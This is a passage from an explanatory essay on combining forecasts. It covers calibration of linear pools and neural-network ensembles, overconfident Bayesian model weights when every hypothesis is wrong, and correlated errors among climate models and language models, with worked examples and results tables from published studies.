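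A correction estimated from a short record can easily make the pool overconfident. Suppose Ana and Ben don't know how much evidence they share, and multiply their log odds by the factor that would have given the best log score on past coins. The right factor is 2. Only coins on which they agreed and were both wrong count against a larger factor, and this happens just 4% of the time. The chance that it never happens is 44% over 20 coins and under 2% over 100. If it never happens, the best-fitting factor is infinite, so they will announce certainty whenever they agree.

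Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, studied the same problem by simulating forecasts of the date of the first hard freeze. Each of two sources had information about the coming season that the other lacked. The linear pool had one fitted number, which set the weights on the two sources. The beta-transformed pool had three, and so did a "Gaussian pool", which averages the sources' probabilities on the scale of normal quantiles and then shifts and stretches the result.

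With 1,000 past years to learn from, the linear pool was underconfident and the two three-parameter methods were close to calibrated when neither source was biased. With 20 past years, the linear pool was still underconfident, but the other two became overconfident. Replacing the normal distribution in the last step of the Gaussian pool with a Student t distribution largely fixed the overconfidence, as it did for the forecaster with three measurements.

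When the two sources were about equally informative, every combination predicted better than either source alone, even with only 20 past years of data. When one source was much better than the other, combining them usually helped a little with 1,000 past years, but with 20 every combination did worse than the better source alone. With so short a record, though, the forecaster might not know which source was better.

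Cunen and colleagues then tried the methods on real forecasts for 103 places in Norway and neighbouring areas. One source was a seasonal forecast issued on 1 September, and the other was a shorter-range forecast issued on 30 September. For each year from 1999 to 2018, they fitted the combinations to the other 19 years. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Score after correcting the sources for bias | Score with uncorrected sources |
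|---|---|---|
| Past freeze dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Shorter-range forecast | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Linear pool | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |
| Gaussian pool | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |

After the researchers corrected the two sources separately, the linear pool did best, and the more flexible methods did worse than using only past freeze dates. With uncorrected sources, the flexible methods did much better than the linear pool, because there was a large error to remove and even 19 years were enough to estimate it roughly. The linear pool's advantage over the seasonal forecast in the first column is only about 3%, so the choice between methods matters less here than correcting the sources.

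Even with a long record, the correction can fail, because it also assumes that forecasters will keep sharing evidence to the same extent. If Ana and Ben estimate a factor of 2 from separate tosses and then start watching the same one, the correction turns a calibrated 80% into an overconfident 94%. Records are also often short because members change, as in Krüger's example of joint forecasting efforts in epidemiology. He suggests that in such cases it is reasonable to start by assuming that all members are equally accurate.

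### Results from forecasting tournaments and economics

Forecasting tournaments can provide longer records. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 questions about international politics and economics. One question was whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expansion of the European bailout fund by a given date. The questions ran between September 2011 and May 2013. Most participants made only one or two forecasts on each question they answered.

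Satopää and colleagues compared several ways of combining these forecasts as they arrived. They fitted each method's adjustable numbers to about nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every question once. Their own model treats each person's log odds as a hidden common value, multiplied by a factor that depends on the person's self-rated expertise, plus noise. It then rescales the estimated common value to give the best score on past questions. The Brier penalties, averaged over all the days on which questions were open, were:

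| Method | All questions | Open 30 days or fewer | Open 31 to 59 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving weighted average | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Beta-transformed average | 0.104 | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| Rescaled log odds | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.111 |
| Hidden-value model without rescaling | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Hidden-value model with rescaling | 0.096 | 0.056 | 0.096 |

The plain average was underconfident, as one would expect from the theorem when forecasters are reasonably well calibrated and have different information. But Satopää and colleagues also found that the participants were underconfident as a group, so averaging was not the only cause. Both corrections to the plain average helped, mostly on the questions that were open for the shortest time. These generally involved little uncertainty, so pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 was usually safe. On questions open for one to two months,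 the corrections barely improved on the plain average, and Satopää and colleagues think the corrections made the forecasts overconfident.

Rescaling the hidden-value model lowered its penalty by only 0.004 overall. Smoothing the noisy daily forecasts seems to have mattered at least as much as restoring confidence. The shortest group had only 36 questions and the middle one only 32, and scores varied widely between questions, so small differences between methods in those columns mean little.

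Simple averages do well without any correction in competitions that ask for a single number. Wang and colleagues note that in the M4 competition, a large time-series forecasting contest, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts. These rankings show that averaging improves the centre of a forecast, but not whether the forecast's stated uncertainty is right.

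Krüger looked for underconfidence in economic forecasts. He forecast the exchange rates of four currencies against the US dollar, basing each forecast on past changes over one of ten periods, from about one to ten years long, and then pooled the forecasts for each currency. Over 550 days, the pooled forecasts were clearly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen.

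However, pooling can't explain much of the result for the Canadian dollar. The worst member had a CRPS of 0.1842 and the equally weighted pool had 0.1824. The members' average CRPS can't be worse than the worst member's, so by Krüger's formula their disagreement is at most 0.0018. Pooling could therefore have added no more than 0.0036 to the gap between the implied and actual penalties, about 2% of the score. The members were probably underconfident before pooling, perhaps because the periods they used included more volatile times.

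He also pooled a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model to predict two measures of US inflation. On average, disagreement between the survey and the model made up about 7% of the pool's stated uncertainty for the current quarter, but it made up about half at the end of 2008 and in the spring of 2020. In both quarters the survey was more accurate because its participants had more recent information about the economy than the model did. A test on about 100 forecasts found no sign that the pool was underconfident, but with so few forecasts it could have missed a modest effect.

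### Ensembles of neural networks

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they averaged the predictions of neural networks. They commonly train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and call the average a "deep ensemble". Single networks are often overconfident, and early studies found that ensembles were better calibrated, which led to a widespread belief that averaging improves calibration in general.

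Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that the effect of averaging on calibration depends on the networks. They trained networks to sort 50,000 small photographs into 100 classes and measured the average gap between the networks' confidence in their chosen class and the share of choices that were right. They also recalibrated some forecasts by temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one. With two classes, this multiplies the log odds by a constant.

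| Forecast | Calibration error (percentage points) | Log score penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Average, recalibrated after pooling | 3.4 | 0.77 |

The original networks were overconfident, so averaging reduced their calibration error. When each network was recalibrated first, averaging produced underconfident forecasts and made the calibration error six times as large. That average still had a better log score than any single network because it was right more often. Recalibrating after averaging kept the gain in accuracy and removed most of the underconfidence.

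The effect was just as strong with little training data. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on about 1,000 photographs in ten classes, using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Single networks trained without mixup were very overconfident, with a calibration error of 20.7 points, while those trained with it tended to be slightly underconfident, with an error of about 7 points. Averaging the 30 networks raised accuracy from 66% to 71% but doubled the calibration error to 13.9 points. An average of four networks already had an error of 12.4 points.

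Recalibrating the pool with 50 extra labelled photographs reduced the error to 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across different choices of photographs. The correction involved estimating only one number, and Rahaman and Thiery found that more flexible versions overfitted such a small set.

They also derived a formula for yes-or-no predictions, in which averaging lowers confidence by twice the networks' disagreement. Krüger's theorem of 2026 extends this to forecasts of a single quantity or several at once. It applies to people, weather models and neural networks because it depends only on the probabilities they give.

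*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. For any photograph, each network assigns the ensemble's chosen class at most as much probability as it assigns its own first choice. The ensemble's average confidence therefore can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must be underconfident.

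In their experiments on the same 100 classes, recalibrating after pooling helped some types of network more than others. It cut the calibration error from 11.6 points to 2.2 for a small, older design, but hardly changed it for one modern design, where the error was already 1.6 points.

A single correction for all predictions can also make some of them worse. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained on few photographs were more overconfident on images less like their training images. Sharpening every forecast by the same amount would make forecasts for these images even more overconfident. Wu and Gales used 5,000 photographs to fit a separate correction for each of six levels of confidence. Compared with a single correction, this reduced the calibration error for two of their four types of network, from about 1.8 points to between 1.2 and 1.3, and slightly increased it for the other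 two.

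## How the weights become overconfident when every hypothesis is wrong

A linear pool with fixed weights tends to be underconfident. Bayesian model averaging can instead be overconfident, because Bayes' rule changes the weights as data arrive. If every hypothesis is wrong, nearly all the weight can end up on one of them by chance.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a fair coin and a forecaster who gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Both are wrong by the same amount, so on average the tosses favour neither.

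Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 nats with equal probability at each toss, and they tend to get further from their starting value as the tosses continue. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which makes the odds about 370,000 to one.

A hypothesis reaches a weight of 99% only when the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 12, which takes at least 12 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the weights lie between 1% and 99% only if there are between 495 and 505 heads, which happens in about 27% of datasets. That share falls to 9% after 10,000 tosses and to less than 1% after a million.

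Suppose the coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses. About 22% of runs with a fair coin are at least this uneven, yet the odds on 0.6 over 0.4 are 11 million to one. The odds are this high only because 0.4 fits even worse than 0.6, which itself fits poorly. The 0.6 hypothesis predicts 600 heads with a standard deviation of about 15, so the result is five standard deviations too low.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, make the general point that posterior weights don't measure how far a model is from the truth. They suggest treating each observation's log scores as data and estimating the average difference between models, along with its uncertainty. With 520 heads, the 0.6 hypothesis leads by 0.016 nats per toss, but the standard error is 0.013, so there is no clear winner by this method.

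If we replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly closer to the truth, the new hypothesis has an average advantage over 0.6 of 0.0074 nats per toss, so its weight will eventually approach 1. After 1,000 tosses, it has more than 99% of the weight in about 59% of datasets, but 0.6 has more than 99% in 14.8% of them. So when one hypothesis has more than 99% of the weight, it is the worse one about one time in five.

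This could not happen so often if one of the two hypotheses were true. The ratio of the data's probability under the false hypothesis to its probability under the true one would then average 1 over datasets from the true hypothesis, because that average is the sum of the false hypothesis's probabilities for all possible datasets. The ratio could therefore reach 99 in at most one dataset in 99. With 0.42 and 0.6, both false, the worse hypothesis gets more than 99% of the weight in over 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

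### Good, bad and ugly behaviour

Yang and Zhu also worked out what happens to the weights in very large datasets when two hypotheses are equally right or equally wrong. They call the three possible outcomes good, bad and ugly.

The weights behave well if they settle on one sensible value, which happens when the hypotheses are identical or overlap. Suppose one hypothesis allows a coin to have any bias between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other allows any bias. Within each hypothesis, all permitted values are equally plausible at the start. If the coin is fair, the weight on the narrower hypothesis approaches 5/6, because it puts five times as much prior probability near 0.5.

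The weights behave badly if they keep varying from one dataset to the next, however large the datasets are. Suppose a balance has no bias, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. Under one hypothesis it reads too low by some unknown amount, and under the other it reads too high. Both fit best with a bias of zero, where they make the same predictions. If the forecaster knows the size of the errors, the weight on either hypothesis is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she thinks the errors are smaller than they are, the weights cluster near 0 and 1.

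The behaviour is ugly if one hypothesis gets almost all the weight in half of the datasets and the other gets it in the rest, as happens with the fair coin. This requires two equally wrong hypotheses that still make different predictions at their best-fitting values. Adjustable parameters don't prevent it. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the mean of some measurements is a free parameter in both hypotheses, but the standard deviation is fixed at 2 in one and 0.62 in the other. The true value is 1, which makes the hypotheses equally wrong, and the weights again go to 0 or 1.

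Lowering the first hypothesis's standard deviation from 2 to 1.83 makes it slightly better than the second, which understates the spread. With 100 measurements, the second hypothesis still gets more than 99% of the weight in 5% of datasets.

More data generally don't fix this kind of problem. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but the effect of a wrong model usually doesn't. The problem also affects intervals for a single parameter. If the forecaster thinks the balance's errors are a third of their real size, her 95% intervals for its bias will contain the true value only about 49% of the time, whether she takes a hundred measurements or a million.

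The weights can also keep moving towards more complicated hypotheses. Choi and colleagues fitted the velocities of 4,215 galaxies with mixtures of normal distributions and used Bayes' rule to weight the possible numbers of components. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the weight shifted to mixtures with more components. No finite mixture matches the data exactly, so larger samples keep revealing small errors that another component can reduce.

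### Why evolutionary trees get probabilities near 100%

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian analyses of DNA are sometimes too confident about evolutionary trees. These analyses give most groupings of species a probability of 100%, so biologists often report only the exceptions. Some of these results can't be right, because analyses of the same data with different models of evolution sometimes strongly support conflicting trees. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, published in 1996, gave a tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in their DNA.

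*Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) compared posterior probabilities with bootstrap support, which is the share of resampled datasets in which a grouping appears. Groupings with a posterior probability of 100% had bootstrap support of only around 80%. This doesn't prove that the posterior probabilities were too high, since bootstrap support is not the probability that a grouping is correct.

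Yang and Zhu's explanation is that a tree predicts DNA sequences only when combined with a model of how DNA changes, and that model is always too simple, so every combination is wrong, even the one with the true tree. If the true tree is only slightly less wrong than its rivals, the comparison resembles the one between 0.42 and 0.6. This could also explain why an oversimplified model gave trees probabilities that were much too high in the simulations in an earlier section.

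One test of the idea used simulated DNA from four species. The branch separating the two true pairs of species was very short, and some positions changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed that all positions changed at the same rate. With 1,000 positions, a wrong tree got a probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets. With 10,000 positions, this rose to 16.6%, although the theory predicts that the true tree will be favored once there are enough data.

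Another possible explanation is that standard models treat positions in a DNA sequence as independent, so they overstate the amount of evidence if the positions affect each other. Yang and Zhu think this is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, the problem should be worse in protein-coding genes than in other DNA, where positions probably evolve more independently, but the evidence suggests the opposite.

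It is less clear what the weights should do when all the hypotheses are wrong. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that one could blame the user for leaving out the true hypothesis. If the forecaster adds 0.5 to her list of coin hypotheses, the problem goes away. The equivalent for trees is to add a tree in which all the species split at the same moment, but biologists may find this implausible, and the results then depend heavily on that tree's prior weight. Yang and Zhu also argue that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model, since no model of evolution is exactly right.

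### When overconfident weights harm the forecast

Overconfidence about hypotheses need not harm predictions much. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. If all the weight moves to 0.6, the forecast becomes 0.6, and the expected log score is only 0.02 nats worse per toss. But the weights would badly mislead someone who wants to know which hypothesis to believe. Biologists are usually in this position, because they want to know the tree.

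The small losses add up. Over the first 12 tosses, a forecaster who updates the weights loses an average of 0.04 nats to one who keeps them equal, and over 1,000 tosses she loses about 16. The earlier guarantee still holds, so her total penalty never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2. But both hypotheses predict worse than their even mixture, so staying close to the better one doesn't help much.

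Minka (2002) gives an example with greater harm in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. Three circles of about the same size overlap on a page, and a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle also represents the hypothesis that the "o" points are those inside it. All three hypotheses are wrong, but a majority vote among them classifies every point correctly.

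Bayesian model averaging starts with equal weights, so at first it uses this vote. As the data grow, it puts more and more weight on the top circle, which happens to fit slightly better than the other two, and its accuracy on new points falls. Minka was responding to an earlier comparison in which Bayesian averaging had done worse than other ways of combining models. He argued that Bayesian averaging is a soft form of model selection, because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data and estimates which one.

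Minka points out that the weights would eventually settle on one hypothesis even if the two error rates were 20% and 19.99%. The weights may become extreme long before there are enough data to tell which hypothesis is better. Suppose each of two circles gives its own classification a probability of 0.8, so every extra error divides its odds by four. If the circles disagree about 10% of points, their error counts will typically differ by about 10 after 1,000 points, almost entirely by chance, which is enough to produce odds of a million to one.

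Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, measured the effect in regression. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast do best on data held out from fitting. Clarke compared it with Bayesian averaging and with picking the model that had the most posterior weight. There were three models, each using a different set of three predictors, and 100 observations. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated coefficients:

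| True model | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Picking one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model on the list | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Predictors from all three models | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Predictors from two models, plus one missing from the list | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Predictors from the first model, plus two missing from the list | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Bayesian averaging and picking one model tied for best when the true model was on the list. Stacking did clearly better than either when the true model combined parts of several candidates. In these cases Bayesian averaging was barely better than picking one model, probably because one model had most of the weight. Stacking had no advantage in the last row, where the second and third models added nothing useful.

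In another of Clarke's tests, each model was nearly right but used the square of one predictor in place of the predictor itself. With three such models and 50 observations, Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.37 and the best version of stacking had an error of 0.28. With five models, the errors were 0.24 and 0.21. In a third test, stacking beat Bayesian averaging only when its weights had to be positive. Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.98, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 for the versions of stacking with only positive weights and about 1.35 for those that allowed negative weights. Clarke concludes that Bayesian averaging is best when the list includes the true model or one close to it, and that stacking is generally more robust when it doesn't.

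The same concern applies when a language model writes the candidate statistical models. There is no reason to expect the true model to be among them, so *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) replaces the posterior weights with stacking.

### What makes the weights swing

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculated how much the weights vary between datasets. They used the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data. It equals the posterior odds if the prior weights are equal. For two linear regressions that assume the same known amount of noise, they derived:

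variance of the log Bayes factor = r × d + r² × c / 2

Here r is the true variance of the noise divided by the variance that the models assume. The quantity d measures how far apart the two models are. It is the sum, over all observations, of the squared difference between their best possible predictions, divided by the assumed variance. Finally, c is roughly the number of adjustable parameters that the two models don't share.

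Suppose two equally good models each have two parameters of their own, and their best predictions differ by one assumed standard deviation on each of 20 observations. Then d is 20 and c is 4. If the assumed standard deviation is correct, the log Bayes factor has a variance of 22, so it typically favors one model or the other by about 4.7 nats, or odds of about 110 to one. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, r is 4 and the log Bayes factor typically favors one model by about 10.6 nats, or odds of about 40,000 to one.

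The variance depends directly on how much the models differ from each other, not on how wrong they are. In the coin example, when the truth is 0.5, a hypothesis of 0.42 gains an average of 0.0074 nats per toss on both 0.6 and 0.4. But the random swings are about nine times as large against 0.6, because 0.42 and 0.6 lie on opposite sides of the truth. After 1,000 tosses, 0.42 almost always beats 0.4 decisively but still often loses to 0.6.

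Draper recommended comparing widely different models so that the list of hypotheses reflects the real range of uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues point out that this works if the list also includes many models in between, but that a few models far apart are very likely to produce overconfident weights. Models that share most of their parameters, such as regressions that differ by one predictor, should be safer.

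Oelrich and colleagues also looked for overconfidence in published research. One case was a well-known model of the economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which describes seven economic series. Smets and Wouters had compared it with eight variants, each with some parameters fixed. One variant had 99% of the posterior weight and the original model had the other 1%.

Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of the data 1,000 times and recalculated the weights. Only 35% of the resampled datasets gave any one model more than 99% of the weight, and five different models reached that level. Some instability is normal, since even a true model with 99% of the weight in one dataset could easily have 80% in another. But a false model should very rarely reach 99% when the true one is on the list, so seeing five models reach it suggests that the original 99% was too high. Smets and Wouters themselves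 kept using the original model.

The second case was an imaging study of how three brain regions process speech. The analysis gave a probability of 100% to the hypothesis that sound input reaches only one particular region. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 participants, most of the resampled datasets very strongly supported that region, but some supported another just as strongly, and very few gave an uncertain result.

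Uncertainty about a continuous parameter often causes less trouble. If the coin forecaster allows every bias between 0.4 and 0.6, her weight will gather around 0.5. In a blog post on the paper, Gelman (2024) writes that he is usually happy with ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, but that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better for separate models. He considers this an open problem, because one can always embed separate models in a continuous family or divide a continuous family into separate models.

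### A good log score with the wrong weights

However, a continuous family is not always safe. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports a failure in ordinary regression. The failure resembles the one in Grünwald and Langford's earlier constructed classification problem, but it occurs in models that statisticians use every day.

The outcome depended on four predictors, plus noise. The forecaster had 50 predictors and averaged over models that used none of them, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise variance was the same for all observations. In fact, a coin toss decided whether each observation was "easy", with the outcome and every predictor exactly zero, or noisy, with twice the average noise variance. The model with the right four predictors was still the best one, because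 it gave the correct average outcome for any predictor values and the correct overall noise variance.

The weights moved to models with far too many predictors, even though the easy points lie exactly where the correct model predicts. Up to about 100 observations, the average's squared error was about three times that of the best model, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered at larger sample sizes, but this took many more observations when there were 100 predictors to choose from. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points and gave all observations the same noise, Bayesian averaging worked very well.

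The mixture's high squared error does not contradict the guarantee on its log score, which was better than the best model's during the same period.

A version of the experiment with a single predictor shows how this can happen. The true curve is a flat line at zero, and the models are polynomials of degree up to 50. Wiggly curves with little noise get more weight. Half the data lie at a single point, so nearly all of these curves pass through it, but they differ elsewhere. Their average forecast is therefore very narrow at that point and much wider everywhere else.

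No single model on the list can make such a forecast, because each one assumes the same noise everywhere. But the forecast resembles the real data, which have no noise at the easy point. If the mixture's variance there is a tenth of the best model's, for example, the mixture gains 1.15 nats on every easy observation. It loses some of this at the noisy points, where its forecasts have the wrong centre, but it gains overall. A single wiggly curve would predict the noisy points very badly, because its forecast is too narrow there.

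A mixture can predict better than the best model on the list while putting most of its weight on bad ones. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary Bayesian averaging is fine for someone who cares only about the log score. It misleads someone who wants an accurate point forecast or wants to know which predictors matter. For those purposes, they recommend a learning rate that reduces the data's influence on the weights.

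An unusually good log score for the mixture can be a warning that every model in it is wrong. By the argument about ratios above, if one of the models is true, the probability that the mixture beats it by K nats or more is at most e to the power −K. In one run of the experiment, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best model after about 90 observations. If that model had been true, the chance of this would have been less than one in ten trillion.

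Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a particularly nasty example, and they say that further study is needed to find out whether the effect occurs in real data. The effect was weaker when the easy points had a little noise. But it was worst with fewer than 100 observations, so a small sample did not prevent it.

### How much protection sparse data give

A small sample protects a forecaster whose hypotheses are close together, because a few observations can't move the weights far. It protects her much less if the hypotheses are far apart or understate the noise. The table shows how often one of two hypotheses gets at least 99% of the weight when the coin is fair. In the middle column, the forecaster mistakenly counts every toss as two independent ones.

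| Tosses | 0.4 against 0.6 | 0.4 against 0.6, each toss counted twice | 0.2 against 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 34% |
| 20 | 1% | 26% | 50% |
| 50 | 12% | 48% | 67% |
| 100 | 27% | 62% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 87% | 92% |

With hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8, four heads in a row are enough. Forecasting 0.8 for a fair coin also adds about 11 times as much expected log loss per toss as forecasting 0.6.

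A forecaster who underestimates the noise can put nearly all the weight on one hypothesis after a single observation. Suppose the forecaster with the unbiased balance thinks its errors have a standard deviation of one third, when the true figure is 1, and her prior for the bias has a standard deviation of 1. After one measurement, she has about a 41% chance of being more than 99% sure of the direction of the bias. If she used the correct standard deviation for the errors, that chance would never exceed 2%, however many measurements she took.

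Sparse data also make the mistake harder to notice. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, a simple check shows that 0.6 fits badly. But if a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten, the odds on 0.8 against 0.2 are 256 to one, so the forecaster is more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis. The same check would not reveal the error, because seven heads is close to the eight expected under 0.8.

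## Shared errors and missing hypotheses

Forecasters naturally trust a forecast more when ten models agree on it, which is reasonable if the models could easily have erred in different directions. But models that share data, code or assumptions may agree even when they are all wrong. Models may also agree because none of their builders thought of the true hypothesis.

### Bias, variance and covariance

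Suppose M forecasters estimate a quantity, and someone takes the plain average of their estimates. The expected squared error of that average is:

bias² + V/M + (1 − 1/M) × C

The bias is the average of the forecasters' systematic errors, V is the average variance of their errors, and C is the average covariance between the errors of two different forecasters. *DICE* (2021), a paper on ensembles of neural networks, credits the formula to Ueda and Nakano (1996). The last two terms come from the variance of an average, which is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M².

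If ten unbiased forecasts have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, their average has an error variance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 and a standard error of 0.8. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.32. When the errors are normal, a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will report 95% intervals that contain the truth only about 56% of the time. Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because the standard error can't fall below 0.77.

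Another way to express this is the effective number of forecasts, which is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be equally accurate. For M forecasts with correlation r between each pair, it is M/(1 + (M − 1)r). The ten forecasts above are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.6 the effective number stays below 1.7 however many forecasts are averaged.

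Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the forecasters share. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Model averaging in ecology*, point out that biases can partly cancel if some models err upwards and others downwards. Whether a shared error counts as bias or covariance depends on which cases we average over. If ten thermometers hang on the same sunny wall, they may all read two degrees too high this afternoon, which is a bias. Over a year of sunny and cloudy days, the same fault makes their errors rise and fall together, so much of it appears as covariance.

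The formula applies to squared error and arithmetic averages. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains that the derivation fails for other ways of combining forecasts, such as majority votes. Shared errors still do harm in those cases, but the effective number is only a rough guide.

### Near-copies of one hypothesis

Related hypotheses cause a further problem in Bayesian model averaging, because each of them usually gets its own share of the prior. In the example of the coin whose chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the forecaster might replace 0.8 with five near-copies: 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. If she gives all seven hypotheses equal weight, the near-copies together start with 71% of the weight, whereas 0.8 alone had 33%. After one tail, she still gives heads a probability of 0.53 on the next toss, compared with 0.38 under the original three hypotheses.

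As with any badly chosen prior, the data have to outweigh the group's fivefold advantage over a single hypothesis, and a few tosses may not be enough.

One remedy is a "dilution prior", which Yao traces to George (2010). The forecaster gives each cluster of similar models one share of the prior and divides that share among its members. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) does this for regression by grouping related predictors and giving each group the same total probability. In the coin example, each near-copy would get a fifth of a third of the prior, and the forecast after one tail would return to about 0.38.

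The remedy can cause trouble if the forecaster later judges the hypotheses one by one. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) considers a rule that keeps every predictor with at least half of the posterior weight. If several copies of a useful predictor share its weight, each may fall below one half, and the rule may drop them all. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a copy. For a coin, she can avoid this question by spreading her prior evenly over all possible biases. Yao recommends using a continuous family of this kind instead of a long list of weak models.

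Voting has the same problem. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studies groups of AI models that answer questions about images. Every member of a large family of nearly identical models gets a vote, but together those votes provide only about as much information as one independent vote. The paper therefore proposes first settling on one vote per family. This has no advantage when all the families are the same size.

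### How climate researchers handle related models

Climate researchers have studied this problem for years because their projections combine dozens of models with overlapping histories. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, describe how research groups share literature, evaluation data and even sections of code. The standard collections contain whatever models institutions choose to contribute, so the collections are not designed to represent the range of plausible climates.

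Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models. They cite an earlier estimate, based on similarity of errors, that 24 models were equivalent to about eight independent ones. The final version of their study, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), sorts the models into 12 main families. Weighting the models by family or code partly reconciled two generations that disagreed about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

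Weighting the models fairly is hard. Allowing one model per institution discards models that differ substantially, and it misses code that institutions share. Weighting by the similarity of the output can penalize accurate models, since they will resemble each other even if their builders worked independently. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that we should want independence only where observations are too weak to show how a process works, because good models ought to agree where the evidence is clear.

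Models can have correlated errors without being copies of each other. Suppose the weather in each model, and in the real world, varies randomly and independently around the same climate, with variance 1. A model's error is its own random variation minus the real one. Any two models' errors share the real variation, so they have a correlation of 0.5, even though both models represent the climate perfectly and neither was copied from the other.

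In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) grouped 51 simulations into 37 models so that repeated runs of the same model wouldn't count extra. They then weighted the models by their fit to observed temperatures. Their estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide was higher than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's and had a smaller standard deviation. But the grouping still treats CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM as separate models, and does the same with EC-Earth3 and EC-Earth3-Veg, although the names suggest that each pair is closely related. The method passed a test on held-out observations, but such a test can't rule out a shared error that affects only later decades. Some of the extra precision may therefore come from counting related models more than once.

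### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared errors more directly in language models because they can give many models thousands of questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

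Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flawed questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people chose. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, which could make the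 models look more alike than they would on clearer questions. But human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the vote's shortfall on the main dataset.

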